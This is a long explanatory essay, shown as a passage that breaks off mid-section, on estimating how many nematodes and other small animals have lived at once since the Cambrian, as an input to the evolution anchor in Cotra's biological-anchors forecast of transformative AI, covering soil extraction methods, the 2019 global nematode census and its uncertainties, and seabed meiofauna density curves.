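# How many nematodes, insects and other small animals have lived at any one time since the Cambrian

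## Why does an AI forecast depend on the number of worms?

Nematodes, or roundworms, are mostly microscopic worms that live in soil, in fresh water, in the seabed and inside larger organisms. They are probably the most numerous animals on Earth. Most estimates of the number alive today are near 10^21, which is more than a hundred billion worms for each human. Arthropods, the animals with jointed legs, come next. They include insects, mites, springtails (small wingless relatives of insects that live in soil) and copepods (tiny crustaceans, many of which drift in the plankton). Nearly every animal alive is a nematode or an arthropod, and this has probably been true for most of the 540 million years since the Cambrian period began.

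Ecologists count these animals because they break down dead plants and feed larger creatures. Since 2020 the count has also been an input to a forecast about artificial intelligence.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI ("TAI"), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured the computation required in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications a computer performs. Nobody knew how many FLOP such a system would need, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, the "anchors" of the title. The lowest starts from the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustments. Four others combine the brain's computing power with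 trends in machine learning or with the size of the human genome, and their medians run from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The highest is the evolution anchor, at about 10^41 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted in a 2022 summary that this is 17 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than Google used to train its language model PaLM.

The evolution anchor got a tenth of the weight in a forecast whose median fell around 2050. That date now looks late. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributed most of the error to the estimate of algorithmic progress, which has nothing to do with animals. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. The evolution anchor matters mostly as something close to an upper bound, an amount of computation that should be enough if methods that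 need less fail. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, called it "very conservative", since machine learning can progress much faster than the trial and error of natural selection.

### The formula

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training transformative AI takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra approximated that amount with a product of three numbers:

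total computation = time since the first neurons × animals alive at one moment × computation per animal

To estimate how long nervous systems have existed, Cotra reasoned that almost all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably arose around when animals split from the other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Cotra took a date of about 600 million years ago from an online database of such splits and rounded it to 10^16 seconds. The unrounded figure is 1.9 × 10^16, but a factor of two hardly matters here.

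For the animals, Cotra used 10^21 individuals, all of them treated as nematodes. For the computation per animal the figure is 10^4 FLOP/s (operations per second), and its only stated support is a footnote that the laboratory nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions between neurons. That works out at a little over one operation per synapse per second. The rest is multiplication:

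10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra based the estimate on worms, although the aim was to reproduce what led to human brains. In Cotra's comparison, seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the nematodes. But there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, whereas Cotra assumed that the number of nematodes was the same throughout. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor over the whole period was tiny, and gave it a nematode's nervous system.

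The formula multiplies its factors together, so an error in any one of them changes the answer by the same proportion. If the average number of animals alive was 10^20, the total is 10^40 FLOP. Cotra's model allows for error by putting a probability distribution on each factor and then adding a further spread of about five orders of magnitude, skewed towards lower values because engineers may well do better than natural selection. Cotra saw good reasons to move the whole distribution lower, but left it in place partly because the total might also be too small. The total omits whatever came before true neurons, and for the simplest ancestors, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra called this decision a fudge. Those are disputes about what to count, but the number of animals is a more ordinary unknown that ecologists and geologists can help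 estimate.

### Where the 10^21 comes from

Cotra's figure for the number of nematodes, 10^21, is the logarithmic midpoint of a range of 10^20 to 10^22 on Brian Tomasik's website, Reducing Suffering. Tomasik writes about the suffering of wild animals and wanted to know how many there are. He labels the table that contains the range "my own amateur estimates".

The method behind it is density times area. Density here means individuals per square metre of ground. Tomasik collected sources that mostly put soil nematodes between 10^5 and 10^7 per square metre, looked at a 1982 review of the literature by Petersen and Luxton, and settled on a range of 10^5 to 10^8. For the area, an estimate by Sundquist (2004) gave 87 million square kilometres of reasonably productive land, which Tomasik rounded up to 100 million, or 10^14 square metres. The product is:

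(10^5 to 10^8 per m²) × 10^14 m² = 10^19 to 10^22 soil nematodes

The area could be off by a few tens of per cent, but the density spans a factor of a thousand, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the density.

This derivation assumes that the number of marine nematodes is of "a comparable order of magnitude" to the number on land, although the oceans cover more than twice as much of the planet. The lower end of Tomasik's published range also does not quite follow from the arithmetic. Adding an equal number of marine worms to 10^19 gives 2 × 10^19, but the table lists 10^20.

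The guess of 10^21 nematodes is still probably right for the present, to within a factor of ten or so. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated the mass and number of every major group of organisms in 2018, after Tomasik had drawn up the table, and also arrived at 10^21 nematodes. A 2019 census found 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the world's surface soils, which is within Tomasik's range but below its middle.

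The formula also needs a figure for the past. Cotra wrote that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has likely "stayed similar", in contrast to the human population, and gave no further argument. In the same passage, she warned that she had not investigated the estimates very thoroughly and expected that more research could easily improve them. The assumption that the population stayed similar needs testing because Tomasik's range starts from the soils of productive land, and the Cambrian had no forests or grasslands for worms to live under.

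### An earlier tally that started from insects

Eight years before Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) attempted a similar calculation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They asked whether engineers could obtain human-level AI by rerunning evolution on computers. Starting with insects, they counted neurons rather than animals, which were what Cotra counted.

They multiplied 10^19 insects, an estimate from 1952, by 10^5 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, to get 10^24 insect neurons. They added an order of magnitude for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and the rest, for a total of 10^25. They did not mention nematodes by name. Then they multiplied by the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends heavily on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, and a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million. A model that also represents the different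 parts of each cell takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the electrical model. Models that lump many neurons together might need only a hundredth or a thousandth of the computation of the very simple model.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low. A billion years in one year is a speed-up of 10^9, so simulating 10^25 neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, the least demanding case, requires 10^34 FLOP/s. These figures are rates, so comparing them with Cotra's total requires multiplying by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year. With the lower end corrected, the range becomes roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

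The lowest estimate from the insect tally is very close to Cotra's 10^41, and all the others are higher. I would not read much into the agreement, because the two sums count different animals and assume different amounts of computation per neuron.

The comparison between nematodes and insects depends heavily on how the animals are weighted. A neuron-weighted count multiplies the number of animals in a group by the typical number of neurons in each. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 between them, fewer than the 10^24 that Shulman and Bostrom gave to insects. However, they said that they were erring on the high side and that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. At 3,000 neurons per insect, the insect total drops to 3 × 10^22, a tenth of the nematodes' total. In his retrospective, Alexander endorses the idea that all animals other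 than nematodes are a rounding error in the evolution anchor. That is far from certain on these figures, so a history of small animals has to follow arthropods as well as worms.

Shulman and Bostrom also held their numbers fixed over time. They multiplied today's number of neurons by a billion years, which they acknowledged was longer than nervous systems have existed. For a good part of that time there were no insects. This matters for estimating the historical total, but it made little difference to their argument, because they expected engineers to save 5 to 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies.

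### Numbers alive, and averages over time

A lawn of 100 square metres with a density of a million (10^6) nematodes per square metre has a standing population, the number alive at one moment, of 10^8. If that number stays constant for ten years, the lawn has supported 10^9 animal-years, which is the standing population multiplied by the years it lasts.

The worms' lifespan does not affect the amount of computation. If each worm lives for a month and is then replaced, 1.2 × 10^10 worms live and die on the lawn in those ten years, but 10^8 nervous systems are active at any moment, and only that number determines how much computation takes place. A count of all the creatures that have ever lived therefore measures something different. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate of 10^30 to 10^40 for that total, but converting such a figure into a standing population requires knowing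 how long the creatures lived.

Suppose that for thirty years before it was a lawn, the plot was a gravel yard with only 10^4 nematodes per square metre. The yard held 10^6 worms and contributed 3 × 10^7 animal-years. The total over forty years is 1.03 × 10^9 animal-years, and dividing by forty gives an average standing population of about 2.6 × 10^7. Someone who counted the worms today and assumed the number had never changed would overstate the average by a factor of about four.

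The evolution anchor has the same structure. If N₁ animals were alive during a stretch of T₁ years, N₂ during a stretch of T₂ years, and so on, the average is

average = (N₁T₁ + N₂T₂ + …) / (T₁ + T₂ + …)

and this average, not the present count, belongs in Cotra's formula. With 10^21 animals throughout the past 540 million years, the total is 5.4 × 10^29 animal-years. At 10^4 FLOP/s per animal that comes to 1.7 × 10^41 FLOP, which is Cotra's result without the rounding of the time.

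Periods when small animals were abundant affect such an average much more than periods when they were scarce. If they had been absent for half of the time and as numerous as now for the other half, the average would fall only by half. To lower it by an order of magnitude, they would have to be scarce for more than nine-tenths of the record. Increases have no matching limit, and a hundred times today's number for a tenth of the time, with today's number for the rest, would raise the average about elevenfold. A short catastrophe, however severe, barely changes the average unless the recovery takes tens of millions of years.

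### The time scale

The past 540 million years or so make up the Phanerozoic, the eon that began with the Cambrian. Geologists divide it into three eras and twelve periods. The dates below come from the 2024 chart of the International Commission on Stratigraphy, which maintains the standard geological time scale. The lengths and shares are calculated from those dates.

| Era | Period | Began (million years ago) | Length (million years) | Share of the Phanerozoic |
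| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paleozoic | Cambrian | 538.8 | 52 | 10% |
| Paleozoic | Ordovician | 486.9 | 44 | 8% |
| Paleozoic | Silurian | 443.1 | 23 | 4% |
| Paleozoic | Devonian | 419.6 | 61 | 11% |
| Paleozoic | Carboniferous | 358.9 | 60 | 11% |
| Paleozoic | Permian | 298.9 | 47 | 9% |
| Mesozoic | Triassic | 251.9 | 51 | 9% |
| Mesozoic | Jurassic | 201.4 | 58 | 11% |
| Mesozoic | Cretaceous | 143.1 | 77 | 14% |
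| Cenozoic | Paleogene | 66.0 | 43 | 8% |
| Cenozoic | Neogene | 23.0 | 20 | 4% |
| Cenozoic | Quaternary | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0.5% |

In June 2026, the International Commission on Stratigraphy (2026) revised the ages of three subdivisions within the Permian and Triassic, but none of the boundaries in the table. The stated errors on those boundaries are at most 1.5 million years, which is negligible compared with the thousandfold range in worm density.

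The last column gives each period's weight in the average. The Paleozoic accounts for 53%, and the Cenozoic, the 66 million years since the large dinosaurs went extinct, for 12%. The Quaternary, with its ice ages and all of human history, has almost no influence on the result, although every direct count of living nematodes comes from its last few decades.

Cotra starts counting about 60 million years before the table begins. Those years make up about a tenth of Cotra's total span, so leaving them out lowers the sum by at most a tenth, unless animals were more numerous then than later.

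## How are soil nematodes counted, and how sure is the total?

Every estimate of the world's soil nematodes starts with someone counting the worms from a soil sample of perhaps a hundred grams. The top 15 cm of the world's soil would make roughly 2 × 10^17 such samples. The largest count so far rests on 6,759 of them, so each one stands for more than 10^13 others. The total depends on how many worms the laboratory misses and how well the sampled places represent the rest.

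### From a soil core to a number per square metre

Soil nematodes are 0.15 to 5 mm long and at most 0.1 mm wide. They live in clumps, for example around roots or in a dung heap, so one large scoop of soil can give a badly misleading count. The laboratory manual *Methods and Techniques for Nematology* (van Bezooijen, 2006) recommends taking many small cores instead. For an ecological survey, the sampler marks out a square of 10 by 10 metres and pushes a tube 1.7 cm wide into the ground 50 times, to a depth of 10 cm. This collects about a litre of soil from about one nine-thousandth of the plot's surface. The sampler then mixes the soil gently, because rough handling kills nematodes, and takes a smaller portion to the next stage.

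Extraction is the stage that separates the worms from the soil. The most common tool is the Baermann funnel, which relies on the worms' own movement. A technician spreads soil on a filter above a funnel of water. The worms crawl down through the filter into the water and sink into a closed tube at the bottom. After one to three days, the technician opens the tube and draws them off.

Sieving separates the worms from the soil by their size and slow sinking. The technician stirs the soil into water, waits about 15 seconds for the heavy grains to settle, and pours the water, with the worms still in it, through finer and finer sieves, down to a mesh of 45 micrometres. Flotation separates them by density, using a centrifuge and a solution of sugar or magnesium sulphate that is denser than a nematode, so the worms float while the mineral grains sink. Unlike the funnel, flotation recovers worms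 that are not moving.

The technician adds water to the extracted worms to reach a fixed volume, say 100 ml, stirs the mixture with air bubbles, and counts the worms in a small portion of it at 25 to 50 times magnification. Van Bezooijen's rule is to count two portions, and a third if the first two counts differ by more than 5%.

The rest is arithmetic. Suppose 10 ml of the 100 ml contains 160 worms, and the extracted soil weighed 100 g, of which 80 g was dry matter. Suppose also that a cubic metre of this soil weighs 1,200 kg when dry. Then:

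160 × 10 = 1,600 worms in 100 g of moist soil

1,600 ÷ 0.8 = 2,000 worms per 100 g of dry soil, or 20,000 per kg

20,000 per kg × 1,200 kg/m³ × 0.15 m = 3.6 million worms per m², in the top 15 cm

The numbers are invented, but the answer is close to the real world average.

### How many worms the laboratory misses

Extraction efficiency is the share of the animals in a sample that the method recovers. Measuring it requires knowing how many nematodes the soil contained before extraction. In *Nematode extraction efficiency is influenced by soil depth and inoculation level*, Schumacher and Grabau (2026) microwaved soil from a Florida peanut and cotton field to kill the nematodes already in it. They then stirred in known numbers of nematodes, waited four hours and extracted them by sugar flotation. They recovered 36% of the free-living nematodes (those that are not parasites) from the top 30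 cm of soil and 25% from soil about a metre down. For the reniform nematode, a parasite of cotton roots, the figures were 47% and 36%.

This result comes from one sandy field, and the worms used in the test had already been extracted from soil once by flotation, so worms lodged in undisturbed crumbs of soil might be harder to get out. But the result agrees fairly well with older ones. Viglierchio and Schmitt (1983), in *On the Methodology of Nematode Extraction from Field Samples*, compared the common methods on three soil types and four species, and found that each recovered less than half of the worms. Schumacher and Grabau give 30 to 80% as the typical recovery, and cite a 1965 experiment in which a settling method recovered 70% of mobile worms.

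The choice of method can change the count severalfold. In *Profiling Nematode Communities in Unmanaged Flowerbed and Agricultural Field Soils in Japan*, the funnel extracted about 10 worms from 10 g of flowerbed soil, and flotation combined with sieving extracted about 41 from the same soil. Small details of the funnel also matter, such as the thickness of the soil layer the worms must crawl through. In *Testing soil nematode extraction efficiency using different variations of the Baermann-funnel method*, Cesarz, Schulz and colleagues (2019) found that a 1 cm layer of silt loam from China yielded 40% more worms per gram than a 2 cm layer and 51% more than a 4 cm layer. They also found that ordinary paper towels let far fewer worms through than the milk filters used in dairies.

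For this reason, an international team has written a standard protocol for a global monitoring network (Tůmová, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Standardized Protocols for Soil Fauna Extraction and a Call for Cross‐Lab Implementation*). It uses the funnel, with at most 1 cm of soil on a milk filter for 72 hours. The team warns that paper towels can cut the yield by more than half. The protocol will make future counts easier to compare, but not the samples already in the world total.

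Nearly all of these errors make the count too low, but a few make it too high. According to van Bezooijen, some bacteria-eating nematodes keep breeding in a sample refrigerated at 4°C, and eggs can hatch during a long extraction. These effects seem small compared with losing half of the worms or more. The funnel misses dormant worms, which can be numerous in dry soil, but that loss matters less here than it would to an ecologist, because Cotra's formula is about computation and a dormant nervous system does very little.

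### The 2019 census

The best current global figure comes from van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*. They gathered existing counts, published and unpublished, and kept those that represented the top 15 cm of soil and came with a location, a date or season, and a record of land use. This left 6,759 samples, collected between 1963 and 2017 but mostly after 2002. About a third came from farmed or otherwise managed land.

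Many of the samples lay close together, so the team divided the land into squares of about 1 km² and averaged the samples within each square. The samples fell in 1,915 squares. The team dropped the 39 in Antarctica, where the environmental maps have gaps, leaving 1,876.

For each square, they then looked up 73 properties on global maps, including temperature, rainfall, soil acidity, soil carbon, sand content, vegetation greenness measured by satellite, and human population density. The same group later released the samples together with these 73 map layers. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020) describes the release, which adds 66 samples from Ireland, for a total of 6,825. Researchers extracted most of the nematodes from the soil with Baermann funnels.

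The team then needed a rule for predicting the number of worms from the 73 properties in places where nobody had taken a sample. They tried 405 models and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To build a tree, a computer looks for the yes-or-no question that best separates squares with many worms from squares with few, such as whether the soil contains more than a certain amount of carbon. It then splits each group with another question, and so on, until the groups are small. The tree's prediction for a new place is the average count in the group where that place ends up. A single tree fits chance patterns in its data too closely, so the computer builds each tree from a random selection of the data and averages the results.

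A random forest predicts density by averaging counts from samples, so it cannot predict a density higher than any in the samples. This protects the total against absurd values. But the model does not flag places unlike any that were sampled. For an unusual stretch of the Sahara, it still averages the counts from whichever sampled squares its decision trees group with it.

Van den Hoogen and colleagues applied the model to about 209 million squares and converted the results from worms per 100 g to worms per square metre, as in the example above. They left out open water and permanent ice and added up the rest, which gave a total of 4.4 ± 0.64 × 10^20 nematodes in the top 15 cm of soil. Bacteria-eaters make up 1.9 × 10^20 of these and plant-feeders 1.25 × 10^20. The rest eat fungi, other animals or a mixture of foods.

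About 38% of the worms live in the sub-Arctic, meaning the tundra and the boreal (northern conifer) forests. The temperate regions have 24% and the tropics 21%. Ecologists had disagreed about whether soil animals are most abundant in the tropics or in the north, and on these data the north wins easily. The 2020 database gives the following counts, in nematodes per 100 g of dry soil:

| Biome | Samples | Mean | Median |
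| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tundra | 148 | 7,298 | 2,695 |
| Temperate broadleaf forests | 2,175 | 4,465 | 2,120 |
| Boreal forests | 669 | 3,959 | 2,016 |
| Temperate grasslands | 627 | 945 | 565 |
| Tropical moist forests | 968 | 914 | 601 |
| Mediterranean forests | 704 | 619 | 374 |
| Hot deserts | 361 | 193 | 44 |

Cold seems to raise nematode numbers indirectly. Dead plants decay slowly in cold, wet ground, so organic matter builds up and feeds the microbes that most nematodes eat. Some warm tropical peatlands, such as those in the Peruvian Amazon, are equally rich in carbon and also have many nematodes. Van den Hoogen and colleagues conclude that organic matter determines nematode numbers and that climate acts mainly through it. This will matter when estimating numbers for warmer ages that had little or no tundra.

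### Checking the total by hand

The land free of permanent ice covers about 1.3 × 10^14 m², so the average density is:

4.4 × 10^20 ÷ (1.3 × 10^14 m²) ≈ 3.4 million nematodes per m²

The census average fits the older literature. According to *Chitin estimation in agricultural soils*, Petersen and Luxton's 1982 review, which Tomasik also used, put the range at 1 to 10 million nematodes per square metre. Schumacher and Grabau cite a range of 2 to 20 million from 2019. The census average is towards the lower end of both ranges, as expected for an average that includes deserts.

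Tomasik's upper limit of 100 million nematodes per square metre now looks impossible as a world average, because even the densest squares on the 2019 map have only about 27 million. His lower limit of 100,000 is about what the map gives for the emptiest squares, so it can't be the average for all land either.

The total can also be estimated without machine learning. The mean across all 6,825 samples is about 2,700 nematodes per 100 g of dry soil. At 1,200 kg of soil per cubic metre, that comes to 4.8 million per square metre, or 6 × 10^20 worldwide. This is probably too high, because almost a third of the samples come from temperate broadleaf forests, where nematodes are dense, and only 361 come from hot deserts. Using the median of 859 instead gives 2 × 10^20, which is probably too low, because the median ignores how dense nematodes are in the richest places, which hold a large part of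 them. The census total falls between these two estimates, so the random forest changes the answer by a factor of about two, and the order of magnitude comes from the samples.

### Can anyone tell whether the map is right?

Van den Hoogen and colleagues tested the model with tenfold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine and compared its predictions with the tenth, repeating this until each part had served as the test. The model explained 43% of the variation in counts between square kilometres that were left out of its training (an R² of 0.43). The R² was 0.86 on the full data, which included the counts used for training.

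Even 0.43 may overstate how well the model predicts. Soil ecologists tend to take many samples around the same research station, so a square in the tenth part often has a close neighbour in the other nine. The model can score well by relying on nearby squares, without having learned anything that would help it a thousand kilometres away. Spatial validation is a harder test that holds back whole regions, so that the model has to predict places far from its data. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, found that such models do badly on this test. They did not test the nematode map, but it was made with the same kind of model. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, name the nematode map as a prominent example of the global maps whose quality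 they question. They ask whether anyone can assess the predictions at all, either for the whole world or for a given place. They also point out that other researchers use these maps to make new ones, which would inherit any errors.

Van den Hoogen and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2019, writing that their accuracy figure might be optimistic and that ideally they would have set some data aside from the start for an independent test. They decided against it because they would have lost coverage of parts of the world, and published maps of the model's uncertainty instead. They also said the model cannot predict local numbers accurately but does better over large areas, where more samples inform the result.

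Spatial validation can also make a map look less accurate than it is. If the held-back regions are very large, the model has to predict places farther from any sample than most places on the real map are. The nematode map's true accuracy is probably between the results of the two kinds of test.

The criticism matters less for a world total than for an estimate of a single field. If the model puts too many nematodes in one square and too few in another, the errors cancel in the sum. The model does err in this way to some extent, since it slightly overstates low densities and understates high ones. An error shared by a whole region would not cancel, and the far north is the main concern. It has the largest share of the nematodes, but the tundra contributed only 148 samples, and the 2020 database paper lists the far north of Canada and Russia among the areas that the samples represent poorly.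 If the true number in the tundra and boreal forests were half or double the estimate, the world total would fall by about 19% or rise by about 39%. An error of that size would be large for a map, but it would hardly change the order of magnitude of the total.

### What the ± leaves out

The ± 0.64 × 10^20 is about 15% of the total. The team estimated the uncertainty by refitting the model, both with different random starting points and on 100 reshuffled versions of the data, and measuring how much the predictions changed. This is a fair measure of how much the answer depends on chance in the model and in the choice of samples. It does not account for an error shared by all the samples, because every refit contains it too.

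The largest such error comes from worms missed during extraction. The census did not correct for them, and van den Hoogen and colleagues mention that extraction can recover less than 50% of the worms in some samples. If the laboratories recovered 80% on average, the true total is 1.25 times the census figure; if they recovered 25%, as in the worst of Schumacher and Grabau's soils, it is four times.

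The census covers only the top 15 cm of soil, but Van Bezooijen puts most nematodes in the top 25 cm, where most roots are. If the next 10 cm were as crowded as the soil above, including them would raise the count by two-thirds. Numbers generally fall with depth, so the real increase should be smaller. Nematodes also live below 25 cm, in some places in large numbers. Schumacher and Grabau cite work that found nematodes around desert roots 15 metres down, and other work that found the reniform nematode at its densest between 40 and 120 cm under cotton. The census also excluded dead leaves on the surface, which contain many nematodes in tropical forests, and soil samples don't include the parasites inside living roots.

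The effect of the seasons is harder to judge. Nematode numbers rise and fall over the year with warmth, moisture and food, and some bacteria-eating nematodes peak in autumn, when fallen leaves begin to decay. Estimating the average population over the year would require samples from every season. People rarely take cores from frozen ground, so the northern samples probably overrepresent the growing season, which may make the total somewhat too high.

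The total also depends on places nobody has sampled, so Van den Hoogen and colleagues checked how much of the land resembles their samples. For 84% of the squares, at least nine-tenths of the environmental properties were within the range of the samples. They also ran a stricter test on combinations of properties, since a place can have an ordinary temperature and an ordinary soil but in a combination that no sample has. Only 62% of the land passed on every combination. Most of the rest is dry land, such as the Sahara and the Arabian Desert, which has few nematodes by any estimate and so cannot add much to the total.

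Nematode counts are less certain for the tropics. Braley and Wang (2024), in *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for soil nematode abundance*, say that the global database lacks significant tropical data, and they have begun compiling several decades of counts from Hawaii that are missing from it. The table above shows nearly a thousand samples from tropical moist forests, but the database has only 11 from tropical dry forests.

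No newer worldwide count seems to have replaced the 2019 one. *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, a later conference abstract by van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, repeats the same total and describes its work on future climates as preliminary.

### A range for soil

The two largest corrections, for extraction and for depth, both raise the total. For a best guess, suppose that the laboratories recovered half of the worms and that deeper soil and leaf litter add a fifth:

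4.4 × 10^20 × 2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21

For a low estimate, suppose that the laboratories recovered 80%, that deeper soil adds nothing worth counting, and that the map overstates the total by a factor of 1.8 because of the season, the choice of sites or a shared error in the north:

4.4 × 10^20 × 1.25 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 3 × 10^20

For a high estimate, suppose that the laboratories recovered only a quarter and that deeper soil and litter add 70%:

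4.4 × 10^20 × 4 × 1.7 ≈ 3 × 10^21

The factors of 1.2, 1.7 and 1.8 are judgements, and someone else might choose slightly different ones. But the total would fall outside the range of 3 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 only if there were several large errors in the same direction. That range spans one order of magnitude, compared with three for Tomasik's soil range. Its middle, about 10^21, excludes seabed nematodes but already equals the number Cotra used for all the nematodes on Earth.

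## How many nematodes live in the seabed?

Counts suggest that far fewer nematodes live in the seabed than in soil, mainly because most of the seabed lies several kilometres down, where little food arrives. The sea covers about 3.6 × 10^14 m², almost three times the area of ice-free land, so a fairly modest density of nematodes in the seabed would match the number in soil. Tomasik assumed that the two numbers are similar when estimating a range for the total.

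### From a core of mud to a density

Marine biologists use sieves to sort seabed animals by size. Meiofauna are the animals that pass through a mesh of 0.5 to 1 mm but are caught by one of about 32 to 63 micrometres. Most are nematodes, and tiny crustaceans are usually the next most numerous group. Macrofauna, such as most clams, snails and bristle worms, are too large to pass through the coarser mesh. Many surveys report only the total for each size class, so estimates of the number of marine nematodes worldwide usually start from counts of meiofauna.

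Hauquier, Durán Suja and colleagues (2015), in *Different Oceanographic Regimes in the Vicinity of the Antarctic Peninsula*, counted nematodes at four stations about 500 m deep. At each station they made three drops with a multicorer, a frame of plastic tubes that settles slowly into the mud. A faster device would push a wave of water ahead of it and wash away the surface layer, where many of the animals live. The researchers took one tube of mud, 57 mm across, from each drop, cut the top 5 cm into slices and preserved them in formaldehyde.

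In the laboratory, they washed each slice through a 1 mm sieve onto a 32 micrometre one, then separated the animals from the mineral grains by flotation, as some soil laboratories do. Many laboratories also dye their samples with rose bengal, which turns animal tissue pink and makes small worms easier to see. The last step is to count the animals under a microscope.

Studies usually report nematodes per 10 cm², which can be multiplied by 1,000 to give the number per square metre. The four stations had between 2,751 and 5,532 nematodes per 10 cm², or 2.8 to 5.5 million per square metre, about the same density as in an average soil. Nematodes made up 75 to 96% of the meiofauna, which is fairly typical. *Low endemism, continued deep-shallow interchanges, and evidence for cosmopolitan distributions* (Bik, Thomas and colleagues, 2010) gives a range of 85 to 96% for the deep sea.

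### Food and depth

The two Antarctic stations on the Weddell Sea side had more nematodes than the two in Drake Passage, although the surface water above them contained less algae at the time. The Weddell Sea sediment, however, had up to 100 times as much pigment from algae, probably left over from a bloom that followed the melting of the sea ice. The two sides had similar numbers of nematodes in the top centimetre, but in the Weddell Sea they stayed numerous further down, where there was still food.

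Except around hot vents and seeps, the animals of the deep seabed depend on organic matter that sinks from the surface or drifts in from the coasts. Bacteria and drifting animals consume much of it on the way down, so the supply shrinks with depth. One published equation, used in *Global reductions in seafloor biomass in response to climate change*, relates the mass of meiofauna to the food supply:

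log₁₀ M = 1.4347 + 0.4428 × log₁₀ F

Here M is the mass of meiofauna in milligrams of carbon per square metre, and F is the carbon sinking past a point 500 m above the bottom, in milligrams per square metre per day. Where there is ten times as much food, the mass of meiofauna is only 2.8 times as great, compared with 4.6 times for macrofauna. The mass of small animals therefore falls more slowly than that of larger ones as food becomes scarce.

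The counts follow the same pattern. Rex, Etter and colleagues (2006), in *Global bathymetric patterns of standing stock and body size*, collected 2,310 estimates of the number or mass of seabed organisms from 128 studies, at depths from 200 to 6,000 m. Of these, 594 were counts of meiofauna. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the density, after removing the effects of latitude and longitude:

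log₁₀ (meiofauna per m²) = 5.644 − 0.000068 × depth in metres

At 200 m the line gives about 430,000 animals per square metre, and at 4,000 m about 240,000. Macrofauna drop from about 3,100 to 270 over the same range. The team checked whether sampler type and sieve mesh could explain the decline. Both affected some counts, but much less than depth did.

Wei, Rowe and colleagues (2010), in *Global Patterns and Predictions of Seafloor Biomass Using Random Forests*, repeated the exercise with a larger database from 175 studies, including 1,148 counts of meiofauna. Their line starts higher and falls faster:

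log₁₀ (meiofauna per m²) = 5.73 − 0.000125 × depth in metres

They also used random forests, the method behind the soil map, to predict numbers and mass across the ocean from 39 environmental properties. The models explained 77 to 88% of the variation in numbers, depending on the size class. They tested this on samples left out of each tree but did not hold back whole regions, so the test has the same weakness as the one for the soil map.

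### From a curve to a world total

Estimating a world total requires the area of seabed at each depth. According to Wei and colleagues, 5.9% of the seabed is no deeper than 200 m and more than 75% is deeper than 3,000 m. The table below has three depth bands, with one rough average depth for each. For the deepest band, which averages about 4,400 m, Rex and colleagues' line gives a base-10 logarithm of density of 5.644 − 0.000068 × 4,400 = 5.345, or about 220,000 animals per square metre.

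| Depth band | Area (m²) | Depth used | Density, Rex and colleagues | Density, Wei and colleagues | Total, Rex and colleagues | Total, Wei and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 200 m | 2.1 × 10^13 | 100 m | 430,000 | 520,000 | 0.9 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 200 to 3,000 m | 6.9 × 10^13 | 1,600 m | 340,000 | 340,000 | 2.4 × 10^19 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Below 3,000 m | 2.7 × 10^14 | 4,400 m | 220,000 | 150,000 | 6.0 × 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^19 |
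| Whole seabed | 3.6 × 10^14 | | 260,000 | 210,000 | 9.3 × 10^19 | 7.5 × 10^19 |

On either curve, more than half of the animals live below 3,000 m, because so much of the seabed is that deep. The shallow shelves have the highest densities but only about a tenth to a seventh of the animals.

Georgia Ray did much the same calculation in *How many neurons are there?* (2017), combining a survey of 128 studies with the area of seabed at each depth to get 9.03 × 10^19 animals, most of them nematodes. The survey is almost certainly that of Rex and colleagues, since the number of studies matches and their curve gives nearly the same total.

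Ray also considered an older claim that both land and seabed have "several million" nematodes per square metre, but could not find the original study. The total Ray calculated from it was 7.4 × 10^20, which looks like 5 million per square metre multiplied by the land area alone. Applying 5 million to the whole planet gives 2.5 × 10^21, a figure Reducing Suffering quotes from another of Ray's articles. The curves give an average seabed density of about a twentieth of 5 million, so the older claim was probably generalised from sites rich in nematodes.

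### Why the curves give too low a total

Both curves describe the logarithm of the density, so a total based on them is too small. Suppose one site has 100,000 animals per square metre and another has 1,000,000. Averaging the logarithms gives about 316,000, but the true average, which a world total depends on, is 550,000. Neither Ray's figure nor the table above corrects for this.

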